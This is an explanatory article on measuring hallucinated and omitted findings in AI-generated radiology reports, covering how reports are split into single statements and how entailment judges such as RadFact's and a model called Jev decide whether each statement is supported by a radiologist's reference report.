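# Measuring hallucinated findings in generated radiology reports by checking entailment against a reference report

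## Generated radiology reports and the two ways they go wrong

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) describes what an X-ray, CT scan or other examination shows. AI models now draft these reports from the images, but a draft can state a finding that is not there or leave out one that is. The people who build or buy these models want to know how often each error happens without paying a radiologist to check every draft. One way to find out is to split the model's draft (the generated report) and a radiologist's report on the same examination (the reference report) into short statements, then check whether each statement follows from the other report. When the model invents findings, fewer of its statements follow from the reference report, and when it leaves findings out, fewer of the radiologist's statements follow from the generated report.

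### What a report contains

Radiologists loosely follow a common format suggested in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*. Four of its parts matter here. The *indication* gives the reason for the examination. The sample indication in *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a guide for patients, is a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer and a new persistent cough. The *comparison* names any earlier examination the radiologist compared with the new one, so the report can call a nodule new or unchanged. The *findings* record what the radiologist saw in each area of the body. The *impression* summarizes the few findings that matter for the patient's care, with possible causes and advice on follow-up.

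Much of the findings section describes things that are absent. The guide's sample includes the line "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." A pneumothorax is air that has escaped into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and a pleural effusion is fluid in the same space. Radiologists report such absences because the doctor who ordered the examination usually wants to rule something out. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) give the example of a CT scan for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. "No pulmonary embolism" answers the clinical question, and they place its omission in their most urgent class of error. Statements like these can take up most of a report. One chest X-ray report in the dataset *RadEval clinically significant errors* mentions a little scarring and otherwise lists only no effusion, no consolidation, no pneumothorax,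 a normal heart outline and normal blood vessels.

Radiologists disagree about how many negative findings to report. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compares six national and international guidelines, only three of which recommend reporting normal findings. The doctors who receive the reports seem more in favor of including them. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 112 of 144 clinicians wanted every organ system addressed, normal or not. Local custom can favor much shorter reports. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists' chest X-ray reports for a Seoul emergency department had a median length of five words. MedGemma, one of the five models they tested, produced a median of 275 words for the same images.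 These differences in habit affect any evaluation that uses one report as the reference for another.

### How a model drafts a report

MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, has a typical design (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, *MAIRA-2*, 2024). It takes in the current frontal image and, where available, a side view, the previous frontal image, the previous report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections of the new report. An image encoder divides each image into 1,369 small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small adapter network converts those numbers into a form that a language model accepts. The language model then writes the findings section and, if asked, marks each finding with a box on the image.

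Models of this kind learn by imitating reports that radiologists have already written, so researchers depend on a few public collections of images and reports, both for training and for testing:

- **MIMIC-CXR** holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations, each with its report, by the count of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*.
- **IU-Xray**, from Indiana University and also known as Open-i, has only about 3,300 reports with a findings section, so Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, used it for testing alone.
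- **PadChest** is a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, from which Bannur and colleagues drew 2,925 test examples.
- **CT-RATE** contains chest CT scans with reports, along with labels for 18 abnormalities.

Hospitals have begun to use generated drafts of radiology reports. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 examinations in a 12-hospital system where the draft appeared within seconds and a radiologist corrected and signed it. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, and colleagues who reviewed a sample blind found no difference in clinical accuracy. On a typical chest X-ray, the radiologists' edits came to about three words for every ten the model had written. The US Food and Drug Administration granted Aidoc's drafting tool for chest X-rays its breakthrough designation, which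 speeds up review but does not permit sale, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai's tool received the same designation in November 2026 and, according to the company's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), remains for investigational use only.

### Hallucinated findings and omissions

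A *hallucinated finding* is one that the generated report asserts without support from the patient's images or records. An *omission* is a finding that belongs in the report but is missing from it. For example, Wang and Li (2026) warn in *HalluCXR* that an invented pneumothorax could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube, and an omitted effusion could delay necessary drainage.

They also counted 44,888 errors in the reports that six models (five of them general-purpose) generated for 856 chest X-rays using three kinds of prompt. Half of the errors were fabrications and 30% were omissions. Most of the rest were faulty inferences or real findings with the wrong location or severity. The models tended to invent common findings, such as lung opacity and pleural effusion, and to miss rare ones. The reports omitted pneumothorax in 71.2% of the cases where the labels recorded it. The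 American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may need immediate intervention.

Hallucination rates from different papers are hard to compare because authors define the word differently. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) also counts omissions as hallucinations. Lim and colleagues count only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a reference to a side view, the patient's history or an earlier examination. If a model reports a pneumothorax that isn't there, they count it as an ordinary false positive. By this narrow definition, 0.3% to 17.4% of the generated reports contained a hallucination, depending on the model, whereas Wang and Li report errors in 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs. The models and prompts also differed, but the definitions alone would have kept the two results far apart.

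The 17.4% figure is for MAIRA-2, and it is slightly unfair because Microsoft built the model to work with earlier images and reports, and the Seoul test supplied none. MAIRA-2 still wrote comparisons with earlier examinations, presumably because its training reports contain many of them.

### True, visible, or in the reference report

Three questions about a generated statement are easy to confuse: whether it is true of the patient, whether the image shows it, and whether the reference report supports it.

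A generated report can state a finding that is true of the patient but not visible on the X-ray. The clearest example is an occult pneumothorax, which a CT scan shows and a plain X-ray does not. When a patient stands, the escaped air rises to the top of the chest and is easy to see. When an injured patient lies flat, the air overlaps with the lung on the image and is hard to make out. *Occult Pneumothorax in Blunt Thoracic Trauma* describes a trauma centre where 81 of 113 patients with a pneumothorax had an occult one. For these patients "there is a pneumothorax" is true, but a model that wrote it from the X-ray alone would be guessing, and a careful radiologist with the same X-ray might well have written "no pneumothorax".

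Lim and colleagues could answer the questions separately because every patient had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. They used the CT as the truth about the patient, had three chest radiologists judge each report while viewing the X-ray, and also had the original report. CT showed a pleural effusion in 202 of 478 patients, and the radiologists' original reports mentioned 87 of these. The best of the five models, AIRead, mentioned 138, but it also reported an effusion in 22 patients who had none, compared with 7 for the radiologists. Some of the effusions the radiologists left out were probably too small to see on an X-ray. Still, if a model correctly reported one of them, the reference report would not have supported the finding.

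Comparing a generated report with a reference report shows only whether the reference supports the generated findings. Researchers use this method because hospital archives hold a report for nearly every examination, while a same-day CT scan or a panel of three specialists is rare and expensive. How well support indicates truth depends on how complete the reference reports are.

### Why shared words are a poor guide

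The oldest automatic scores came from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU computes what share of the words and short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference. ROUGE mostly computes the share of those in the reference that also occur in the generated text. Both take little compute, but they fail on the most common construction in radiology reports.

Suppose the reference report has "no pleural effusion" and the model writes "a pleural effusion". Two of the model's three words match, and so does one of its two word pairs. If the model instead writes "pleural spaces are clear", which is correct, only one of its four words matches, and none of its word pairs do. The incorrect draft therefore scores higher on word overlap than the correct one. In a full report of fifty words, the reversal would hardly change the score, because "no" has the same weight as any other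 word. Synonyms cause the opposite problem. *RadSight* (2026) gives the example of "heart enlargement" and "cardiomegaly", which mean the same thing but share no words.

### Scores that compare clinical content

Later scores compare findings instead of words, and most of them come as precision, recall and F1. *Precision* is the share of what the model reported that is correct. *Recall* is the share of what it should have reported that it did report. If a model names four findings, three of them correct, and the reference contains six, then precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6. A model can push up its precision by naming only what it is sure of, and its recall by naming everything it can think of, so researchers often combine the two in their harmonic mean:

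F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.6. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is only 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

CheXbert is a language model that labels chest X-ray reports using 14 fixed categories, such as edema, consolidation and pleural effusion, marking each as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The CheXbert F1 compares the labels for the generated report with those for the reference report, and some researchers compute it over only five of the categories. It detects the reversed effusion but doesn't account for findings outside the list, or for side or size, so a small left effusion and a large right one count as a perfect match.

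RadGraph uses the body parts and observations in a report rather than a fixed list of diseases. To build it, radiologists marked these in 500 reports, labelled each observation as present, uncertain or absent, and drew links between the marked items ("located at", "modifies", "suggestive of"). A model trained on this markup can turn any chest X-ray report into a graph, and RadGraph F1 measures how much two graphs overlap. In the simplest version, "no pleural effusion" and "a pleural effusion" match on the body part but not on the observation. Xu and colleagues point out that the score depends on how well the extraction model works. In its basic form, it still counts a match only when both reports use the same words for the same thing. Corbière and colleagues add that neither score takes account of how much a finding matters to the patient.

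These scores measured something that BLEU had missed. Delbrouck and colleagues trained a report generator with a RadGraph score as its reward. On MIMIC-CXR, its BLEU score rose only from 10.5 to 11.4, while its CheXbert F1, which was not part of the reward, rose from 44.8 to 62.2. They also used an older score that comes close to checking statements. It credits a medical term in the generated report only if the reference also contains it and the sentence around it does not contradict the most similar sentence in the reference.

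### Entailment and its two ways of failing

That older score still starts by matching terms. The alternative is to check directly whether the reference report *entails* a whole statement, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the report is true. For example, a reference report that reads "Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." entails "there is fluid in the right pleural space", although the wording is different.

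A statement can fail this test in two ways. "There is a right pneumothorax" is *contradicted* because the report rules it out. "There is an old rib fracture" is *not addressed* because nothing in the report confirms it or rules it out. An *unsupported statement* is a generated statement that fails in either way, whether or not it is true of the patient.

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Moderate right pleural effusion" entails "pleural effusion", but the reverse is not true, because the effusion might be small or on the left. A vague draft can therefore pass when its statements are tested against the reference report and fail when the reference report's statements are tested against the draft. RadFact, the metric that Bannur and colleagues published with MAIRA-2, runs both tests for this reason, the first for precision and the second for recall.

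## Splitting a report into single statements

Precision and recall both divide by the number of statements in a report, which depends on how the text is split. Suppose a generated report contains the sentence "No lobar consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax" and the reference report records an effusion but rules out the other two. The sentence is wrong if it counts as one statement, so it scores zero out of one, but it scores two out of three if it is split into three statements.

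A report's original sentences are a poor unit of measurement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, point out that one radiologist may put several observations into a sentence where another writes several short ones, so a sentence count partly measures style. Some sentences are also long or garbled. Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Encoding*, split one sentence from MIMIC-CXR, describing the path of a line (a thin tube) down the patient's airway, into four statements. Another sentence is mostly about paging the referring doctor and yields only one statement, about a faintly visible feeding tube. They had ChatGPT split a selected sample of sentences like these, then trained a smaller, cheaper model to do the same.

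### RadFact's rules

For RadFact, Bannur and colleagues have GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, do the splitting. They give it a short list of rules and some worked examples, and it turns the findings section of a report into a list of sentences with at most one finding each. They use the same prompt to prepare training reports in which radiologists draw a box around each finding. That second use probably explains several of the rules, since the prompt asks for things that one can locate on a chest X-ray or confirm to be absent. The rules are:

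- Split a sentence that describes several findings.
- Leave out clinical speculation and interpretation. The prompt's example is "highly suggestive of pneumonia".
- Leave out recommendations, such as advice to order a CT scan.
- Leave out remarks on the technical quality of the X-ray. The example here is "there are low lung volumes", which often means that the patient did not breathe in fully. Low volumes can also be a sign of disease, and the RadMatch prompt by Corbière and colleagues treats them as a finding.
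- Keep mentions of change, such as "Pleural effusion has increased", because a reader can see the change by comparing two X-rays.
- Process consecutive sentences together when one makes no sense without the other. After "There is a left effusion", the sentence "It has increased" is impossible to check on its own.

One of the worked examples in the prompt splits a report of five sentences into seven statements. The first sentence describes how the patient was positioned and produces no statements. The second describes opacities (pale areas) throughout the lungs "which may indicate diffuse bronchopneumonia", and produces one statement, which keeps the opacities and leaves out the possible bronchopneumonia. The third rules out consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax, and produces three. The fourth produces two, one for the normal heart outline and one for the intact bones. The fifth produces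 one, that there is no free air under the diaphragm.

### An example pair

Here is an invented reference report:

> Small left pleural effusion, slightly increased, with left basilar opacity that may represent pneumonia. The heart is mildly enlarged. No pneumothorax.

And here is a generated report for the same examination:

> Small bilateral pleural effusions. The heart is enlarged. There is a nodule in the right upper lobe. No pneumothorax. The bones are intact.

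A basilar opacity is a pale area at the bottom of the lung. Under RadFact's rules the two reports give these statements:

| Reference report | Generated report |
|---|---|
| R1: small left pleural effusion, slightly increased | G1: small bilateral pleural effusions |
| R2: left basilar opacity | G2: the heart is enlarged |
| R3: the heart is mildly enlarged | G3: a nodule in the right upper lobe |
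| R4: no pneumothorax | G4: no pneumothorax |
| | G5: the bones are intact |

The denominator is therefore five for precision and four for recall. The reference statements no longer include the possible pneumonia, but they still include "slightly increased", attached to the effusion. The rules require keeping that phrase but don't specify whether it should be a separate statement.

### What the conversion loses

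To measure how much splitting changes a report, Bannur and colleagues converted the MIMIC-CXR validation reports into lists of statements. They then scored each list against its original report, using the usual metrics for generated reports. A perfect conversion would lose only the material the rules exclude.

The lists scored 91.2 out of 100 on RadGraph overlap with the original reports. CheXbert's labels were used to measure specificity and recall for each category. Specificity was above 97% in every category, so GPT-4 rarely added a finding that the original report lacked. It also kept most of the original findings, with recall of 96.2% for cardiomegaly and 91.2% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but recall for pneumonia was only 3.4%.

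Bannur and colleagues expected this. Pneumonia is a radiologist's interpretation of an opacity on the X-ray, often given in speculative wording that the prompt tells GPT-4 to remove. But GPT-4 seems to remove more than the hedged mentions. In this comparison they counted CheXbert's "uncertain" labels as negative, so the 3.4% refers to reports in which CheXbert had marked pneumonia as present, and GPT-4 removed it from nearly all of them. Tuberculosis and lung cancer have no category of their own among CheXbert's 14, so the test could not show whether they disappear as well, though under the rule as worded they should.

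The metric can therefore miss a hallucinated diagnosis if the model phrases it as a possibility. Suppose the generated report in the example had said "left basilar opacity, suspicious for cancer". The splitter would keep the opacity and delete the suspicion of cancer. The opacity follows from the reference report, so the statement would count as correct, and the score would not reflect that the model suggested cancer where the radiologist suggested pneumonia. The metric also doesn't penalize a model that reports the opacity but never mentions pneumonia.

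There is still a reasonable case for removing diagnoses, but scoring them separately seems better to me, because the doctor who reads the draft will act on a word like "pneumonia". The case for removal is that a radiologist's conclusions may draw on the patient's history and current condition, which a model can't recover from the image. Yang and colleagues leave out the impression section for this reason. If the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" partly because the patient had a fever, it is unfair to fault a model that saw only the X-ray.

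### Finer and stricter splits

Other metrics keep the hedges. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model called Jev as the judge, the model that decides whether a report supports a statement. They split reports with a small open model, which is instructed to write one finding about one body part per statement. The model must copy words such as "no", "possible" and "cannot exclude" exactly, and keep side, severity, size and change with the finding they describe. It may not infer or reword anything, so "that may represent pneumonia" is kept. If the model's output is unusable, the original sentence is used unsplit, so an occasional statement may still contain several findings.

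The RadMatch prompt by Corbière and colleagues also keeps hedging words as written and counts "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" as an abnormal finding. Much of the prompt covers when to split or merge findings, on the principle that one disease process is one finding. "No pleural or pericardial effusion" becomes two findings because the fluid would be around the lung in one case and around the heart in the other. "Acute fractures of the left 4th to 7th ribs" stays one. RadMatch can also process the impression, which often repeats the findings, so the prompt merges repeated mentions to avoid counting them twice. Where the two sections differ in certainty, the prompt uses the impression's wording because the clinician acts on it. If a report says both "Pneumothorax" and "No pneumothorax", the prompt keeps both so that the contradiction stays visible.

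RadSEM, the metric by Yang and colleagues, has a stricter format. Every statement must pair one place in the body with one finding, normal or abnormal. RadSEM removes anything that doesn't fit, along with exact duplicates. The remaining statements stay in their original order, which doesn't affect the score but makes the list easier to check by eye.

Two of RadSEM's rules change the example. The first splits left from right, so G1 becomes "small left pleural effusion" and "small right pleural effusion". The reference report supports the left one, so the model gets one out of two instead of zero out of one. The rule also applies when a report mentions a paired organ without giving a side. This is harmless for "the kidneys are normal", but taken literally, the rule could turn one abnormality with no stated side into a left one and a right one, when the report described only one. RadMatch leaves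 the side blank in such cases.

The second rule removes comparisons with earlier examinations, so R1 loses "slightly increased". This suits a test of how well a model reads a single image, but it also hides invented comparisons. For example, MAIRA-2 made comparisons with earlier examinations it had never received. RadSEM would delete that wording before scoring the draft, whereas RadFact would keep and check it.

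The table shows how the four sets of rules treat three phrases from the example.

| Metric | "slightly increased" | "may represent pneumonia" | "small bilateral pleural effusions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact | kept | removed | no explicit rule |
| Jev, as used by Huang and colleagues | kept | kept | no explicit rule |
| RadSEM | removed | kept as a detail of the opacity | two statements |
| RadMatch | kept | kept | one statement |

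Methods also differ in how they handle normal findings. *ReportQA* (2026), which evaluates reports through questions and answers, uses a Chinese extraction prompt that skips routine descriptions of normal anatomy, such as a symmetrical chest or a well-filled bladder, but keeps findings that the radiologist explicitly ruled out. "The bones are intact" (G5) could be read as either a routine description or a ruled-out finding. If it were skipped, the generated report would have four statements instead of five.

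*AtomiMed*, another metric from 2026, uses one level of facts for the diseases a report names and a second for their attributes, such as location, shape and severity. In the example, both reports name a small pleural effusion but give different locations. Separating the levels shows that the model detected the effusion but described it partly wrong, which a single verdict on G1 can't show.

### How one phrase changes the score

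R1, "small left pleural effusion, slightly increased", is the clearest example of the effect on the numbers. The generated report mentions small effusions on both sides, which covers a small left one, but it doesn't mention any change.

If R1 is kept as a single statement, it fails, and the model gets no credit for the effusion it found. R1 then adds zero to the number of passing statements, and there are four statements in total. If the splitter makes "the left pleural effusion has slightly increased" a separate statement, the statement that the effusion is present passes and the one about the increase fails, so R1 adds one passing statement and the total rises to five. If the splitter deletes the change, as RadSEM does, R1 passes and adds one passing statement, and the total stays at four.

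The number of statements also changes how much each of the others counts. The generated report misses the opacity in R2, which lowers recall by 25 percentage points with four reference statements but by 20 with five, although nothing about the opacity has changed in either report.

Splitting gives partial credit, but it can count one mistake twice. Suppose the model had written "no pleural effusion". With R1 whole, it would lose one statement out of four. With R1 split, it would lose two out of five, because an absent effusion can't have increased. Also splitting off "small" and "left" would make the effusion count four times as much as "no pneumothorax", only because the radiologist described it in more detail.

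Larger statements can work as well as smaller ones. *MedSNIP* (2026), a study of fact-checking in medical text, groups related claims by clause and finds that these larger units are sufficient, take less work to check and are closer to medical reasoning. In radiology, Huang and colleagues found that using whole sentences instead of single findings barely changed how well their scores agreed with radiologists' error counts. But whole sentences make it harder to see which finding was wrong. Two recall figures are comparable only if the reports were split using the same rules.

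## Deciding whether a statement follows from the other report

Once both reports are lists of statements, the next step is to decide whether the other report entails each statement. Computer scientists call this task natural language inference. The text assumed to be true is the *premise*, the statement being tested is the *hypothesis*, and the usual labels are *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*, which means "not addressed". A radiologist could assign the labels, but every pair of reports needs several, so a model does it instead, and its mistakes directly affect the score.

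### Training a judge on pairs of sentences

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, built one of the first models for judging whether one radiology statement follows from another. They found general medical training data of little use. They trained BERT, a small language model, on MedNLI, which has about 13,000 labelled sentence pairs from outside radiology. It labelled 80.9% of MedNLI's test pairs correctly, but only 53.3% of pairs from radiology reports. Random guessing among the three labels would get 33%.

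Labelling thousands of radiology sentence pairs by hand would have been slow, so Miura and colleagues wrote six rules that find suitable pairs in the MIMIC-CXR reports and label them automatically. The rules compare the medical terms (body parts and observations) in the two sentences and check for negation. The table lists each rule with one of their examples.

| Label | What the rule looks for | Premise | Hypothesis |
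|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | similar sentences, with no new terms in the hypothesis | The heart is mildly enlarged. | The heart appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged. |
| Neutral | similar sentences, with extra terms in the hypothesis | There is no pulmonary edema or definite consolidation. | There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pulmonary edema. |
| Neutral | the same terms, but opposite locations | a small left pleural effusion has newly occurred | Small right pleural effusion has worsened. |
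| Neutral | different terms of the same kinds | There is minimal bilateral lower lobe atelectasis. | The cardiac silhouette is moderately enlarged. |
| Neutral | the same terms, but "normal" in one sentence and "unchanged" in the other | Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette. | Cardiomediastinal silhouette is unchanged. |
| Contradiction | the same terms, with one sentence negated | There are also small bilateral pleural effusions. | No pleural effusions. |

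The rules produced 6,000 pairs, with equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs. Adding these to the training data raised accuracy on radiology pairs by 24.5 points to 77.8%, while accuracy on MedNLI fell by about one point.

The labels are rough, though. In the entailment example, the first sentence doesn't establish that the heart was enlarged before ("again") or that the enlargement might be more than mild, so strictly the pair is neutral. A model trained on many such pairs will tend to label statements as entailed even when they are slightly more specific than the premise.

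The 77.8% comes from a test set called RadNLI. Miura and colleagues built it from 480 pairs of sentences in MIMIC-CXR. Most random pairs would have been neutral, so they chose similar sentences and used an existing model to balance the three labels. A medical expert and a language-processing expert labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, because one sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. This gave 960 labelled pairs, half for tuning models and half for testing them. Where the two experts disagreed, they settled the label with a second language-processing expert, so only one of the three people deciding those labels was a medical expert.

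Miura and colleagues built the judge for the term-matching score described earlier, which cancels a match when the two sentences contradict each other. In one example, the generated report says a left-sided pleural effusion "has increased in size", while the reference report says "There is no left pleural effusion." Both contain "pleural" and "effusion", so plain matching counts the effusion as a match even though the radiologist ruled it out. Adding the judge raised the score's rank correlation with clinical accuracy, measured by CheXbert's labels, from 0.196 to 0.255, which is still weak.

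Later researchers moved from hand-written rules to large language models. Messina and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 154,498 training pairs, then added MedNLI and the RadNLI tuning pairs for a total of about 169,000. Researchers can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose model. In *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (2023), GPT-4 reasoned in writing before answering and beat the best earlier model on RadNLI by 10% in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

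Specialised models were still used. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) relied on one that classified 80.0% of the pairs in its test set correctly.

### One statement against a whole report

A judge of this early kind compares one sentence with another, while RadFact's judge compares one statement with the whole opposing report. This matters when the support is spread over several sentences. Suppose the reference report describes a left effusion in one sentence and a right effusion in another. Only the two sentences together entail "bilateral pleural effusions". In the other direction, the single sentence "bilateral pleural effusions" entails both the left effusion and the right one.

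Thomas and colleagues labelled about 200,000 generated sentences for training, and counted a sentence as correct if at least one reference sentence entailed it. Under that rule, the statement about bilateral effusions would count as a hallucination even though it is correct.

Giving the judge only part of the report doesn't seem to help either. Huang and colleagues kept only the report sentences about the same body part as the statement. On one set of reports, this left 11.2% of the comparisons with no report text. The scores agreed with radiologists no better than before, and the filtering step raised the cost by more than half.

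Bannur and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge for RadFact. They prompted it to assess whether a statement about a chest X-ray is true, given a reference report. The prompt includes ten worked examples, followed by the case to be judged, which consists of one report as a list of sentences and a single statement from the other report. The model repeats the statement, lists the sentences that serve as evidence, and then answers "entailment" or "not_entailment", with no separate answer for a contradiction.

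Bannur and colleagues found that asking the model for evidence before the verdict improved performance. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so the evidence can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

In one worked example, the statement is "Degenerative changes are seen throughout the spine", but the reference report covers only the lungs, the heart outline and the pleural spaces. The evidence list is therefore empty, and the statement fails. In another example, the statement "Left basilar consolidation is present" passes, with "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" as its evidence. If the two sentences were swapped, the statement would fail, because "persistent" means that the consolidation was already there on an earlier X-ray, which doesn't follow from the shorter sentence.

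According to the documentation for Microsoft's *RadFact*, these examples come from a private collection of reports. The developers chose pairs of similar reports and worked with a consultant radiologist to label the statements. They acknowledge that the labels depend partly on how strictly one interprets certain concepts, and that others could dispute some of the labels.

According to the documentation, if the judge fails to answer, for example because the connection times out, the software records the statement as not entailed. A technical fault therefore looks like an unsupported finding when the statement comes from the generated report, and like an omission when it comes from the reference report. The software counts these failures, and Microsoft warns that the results are unreliable if there are many.

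### How often RadFact's judge is right

In 2024, Llama 3 70B gave the correct verdict in 92.0% of test cases and GPT-4 in 93.2%. Bannur and colleagues preferred Llama 3 because it is open and took about 17 seconds per report, compared with GPT-4's 27. Neither their paper nor the documentation gives the number of test cases or their source, so it is hard to know how meaningful the difference is. With 250 cases, for example, the difference would be three verdicts. The figures aren't comparable with the RadNLI results, because this judge had only two possible answers.

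Scoring a report takes six or seven verdicts on average, so if errors were independent, a judge with 92% accuracy would get at least one verdict wrong in roughly two reports in five. Some errors cancel out in the average over a large test set if the judge wrongly passes about as many statements as it wrongly fails, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether it does.

### Verdicts on the example pair

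The judge that Huang and colleagues tested, the commercial model Jev, answers a slightly different question from RadFact's. It has three options for each statement:

- **Supported**: the report also describes the finding, and what it gives for presence, location and severity is compatible with the statement.
- **Contradicted**: the report asserts the opposite, or gives a side or severity that conflicts with the statement.
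- **Not addressed**: the report doesn't mention the finding.

The table shows the results of both approaches on the example pair from the previous section. Each generated statement (G) is tested against the reference report, and each reference statement (R) against the generated report. The verdicts come from applying the two definitions by hand, so a model might decide some of the close cases differently.

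| Statement | Strict entailment | Jev's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| G1: small bilateral pleural effusions | fails: the reference has only the left one | probably contradicted |
| G2: the heart is enlarged | passes | supported |
| G3: a nodule in the right upper lobe | fails: no mention | not addressed |
| G4: no pneumothorax | passes | supported |
| G5: the bones are intact | fails: no mention | not addressed |
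| R1: small left pleural effusion, slightly increased | fails: no mention of a change | probably supported |
| R2: left basilar opacity | fails: no mention | not addressed |
| R3: the heart is mildly enlarged | fails: the degree is open | supported |
| R4: no pneumothorax | passes | supported |

G2 and R3 involve the same two sentences, tested in opposite directions. G2 passes because a mildly enlarged heart is an enlarged heart, but R3 fails because an enlarged heart may be severely enlarged. Jev's criteria give the same answer in both directions because they check whether the descriptions are compatible, and compatibility is symmetric.

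Strict entailment treats a draft that leaves out "mildly" the same as a draft that never mentions the heart. Checking for compatibility instead avoids this, but a vague draft can then pass in both directions. A model could write "the heart is enlarged" for every enlarged heart, whatever the degree, without lowering its score.

G1 is also hard to classify because the reference report doesn't mention the right pleural space. Radiologists normally report an effusion if they see one, so a reader would probably conclude that there was none on the right, but the report doesn't rule it out. Under the rules by Miura and colleagues, a left effusion and a right effusion are neutral towards each other, whereas under Jev's criteria an incompatible side is a contradiction. G1 fails in RadFact either way, but the difference matters when counting contradictions separately from findings that the reference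 report doesn't mention.

### Inferences that need medical knowledge

Judging whether a statement follows from the reference report sometimes requires medical knowledge. A sample query for RadFact's judge contains the statement "There is a new abnormal density filling most of the right hemithorax", meaning the right half of the chest. The reference report mentions only a borderline heart size, no heart failure, no infiltrate and a clearly visible diaphragm. It doesn't mention the right half of the chest, but a density that large would normally hide the diaphragm on that side, so a radiologist would conclude that the report rules it out. A judge without this knowledge would call the statement "not addressed". RadFact's result is the same whether the statement is ruled out or not addressed.

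Medical knowledge matters more when it can change the verdict from fail to pass. Suppose the generated report contains "no pneumonia" and the reference report contains only "the lungs are clear". Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity, and clear lungs have none, so many radiologists would accept "no pneumonia" as a description of the image. But early pneumonia may not be visible yet, so clear lungs don't prove that the patient has no pneumonia, and the statement fails under the strict definition.

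"No pleural effusion" is a similar case. The fluid collects outside the lung, so "the lungs are clear" doesn't strictly rule out an effusion, though a lenient judge might accept the inference. Negative findings make up so much of a report that how a judge handles them could change the score considerably.

*Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* compares RadNLI pairs that require different levels of expertise and finds that GPT-4 also had more trouble with those that depend on radiology knowledge. Writing out its reasoning helped especially with these pairs, apparently because GPT-4 stated the relevant medical knowledge before answering.

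A judge can also apply a general statement too broadly. Huang and colleagues gave Jev a statement about a femur (thigh bone) fracture and a chest X-ray report containing the phrase "No acute osseous abnormality". Jev labeled the statement "contradicted", but the correct label was "not addressed" because a chest X-ray doesn't show the thigh. Jev also misjudged the double negative "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion", which it labeled as contradicted by a report that described a left effusion.

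Both mistakes come from a set of 131 short tests that Huang and colleagues wrote to cover negation, uncertainty and clinical details. Jev gave the expected answer in 125. After looking at the errors, the researchers decided that three of their labels were wrong and that one statement contained more than one claim. With these corrections, Jev got 129 right. They publish both figures because they made the corrections after seeing the model's answers.

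### A test with injected errors

A larger test by Huang and colleagues uses ReXErr, a dataset of radiology reports with inserted errors. Jev compared each of 19,513 sentences, 8,723 with an error and 10,790 unchanged, against the complete original report. It gives a probability for each of its three answers, and the probability that a sentence is not supported is that sentence's error score.

They measured the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered sentence has a higher error score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A perfect judge would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. For eight of the eleven error types, the table shows the share of altered sentences that Jev caught at a threshold of 0.5.

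| Injected error | Sentences | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added medical device | 910 | 0.989 | 94.5% |
| Changed location | 950 | 0.984 | 89.5% |
| False negation | 1,398 | 0.977 | 91.9% |
| Changed severity | 849 | 0.975 | 84.9% |
| False finding | 2,059 | 0.947 | 84.4% |
| Changed device name | 414 | 0.923 | 66.9% |
| Typo | 1,131 | 0.562 | 2.9% |
| Repetition | 380 | 0.485 | 0.3% |

False negation turns a finding into its absence, such as "a left pleural effusion" into "no left pleural effusion". This error barely changes word overlap, but Jev caught more than nine in ten cases. It was weaker on device names, where it missed a third of the errors even though its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high while many errors fall below the threshold.

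Jev was close to chance on typos and repeated words. That is mostly the right behavior for a judge of factual agreement, because misspelling "effusion" doesn't change the finding. But it affects comparisons between judges. DeBERTa, an open entailment model, scored slightly higher than Jev over all eleven error types (0.897 against 0.890) but slightly lower over the eight factual types (0.961 against 0.968).

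The test is easier than real use because an unchanged sentence appears word for word in the report that Jev compares it with, so seeing that the report supports it takes no medical knowledge. Generated reports rarely repeat the radiologist's exact words. The easier test may explain why the two judges look almost equal here, even though Jev agreed much better with radiologists' error counts when scoring whole reports.

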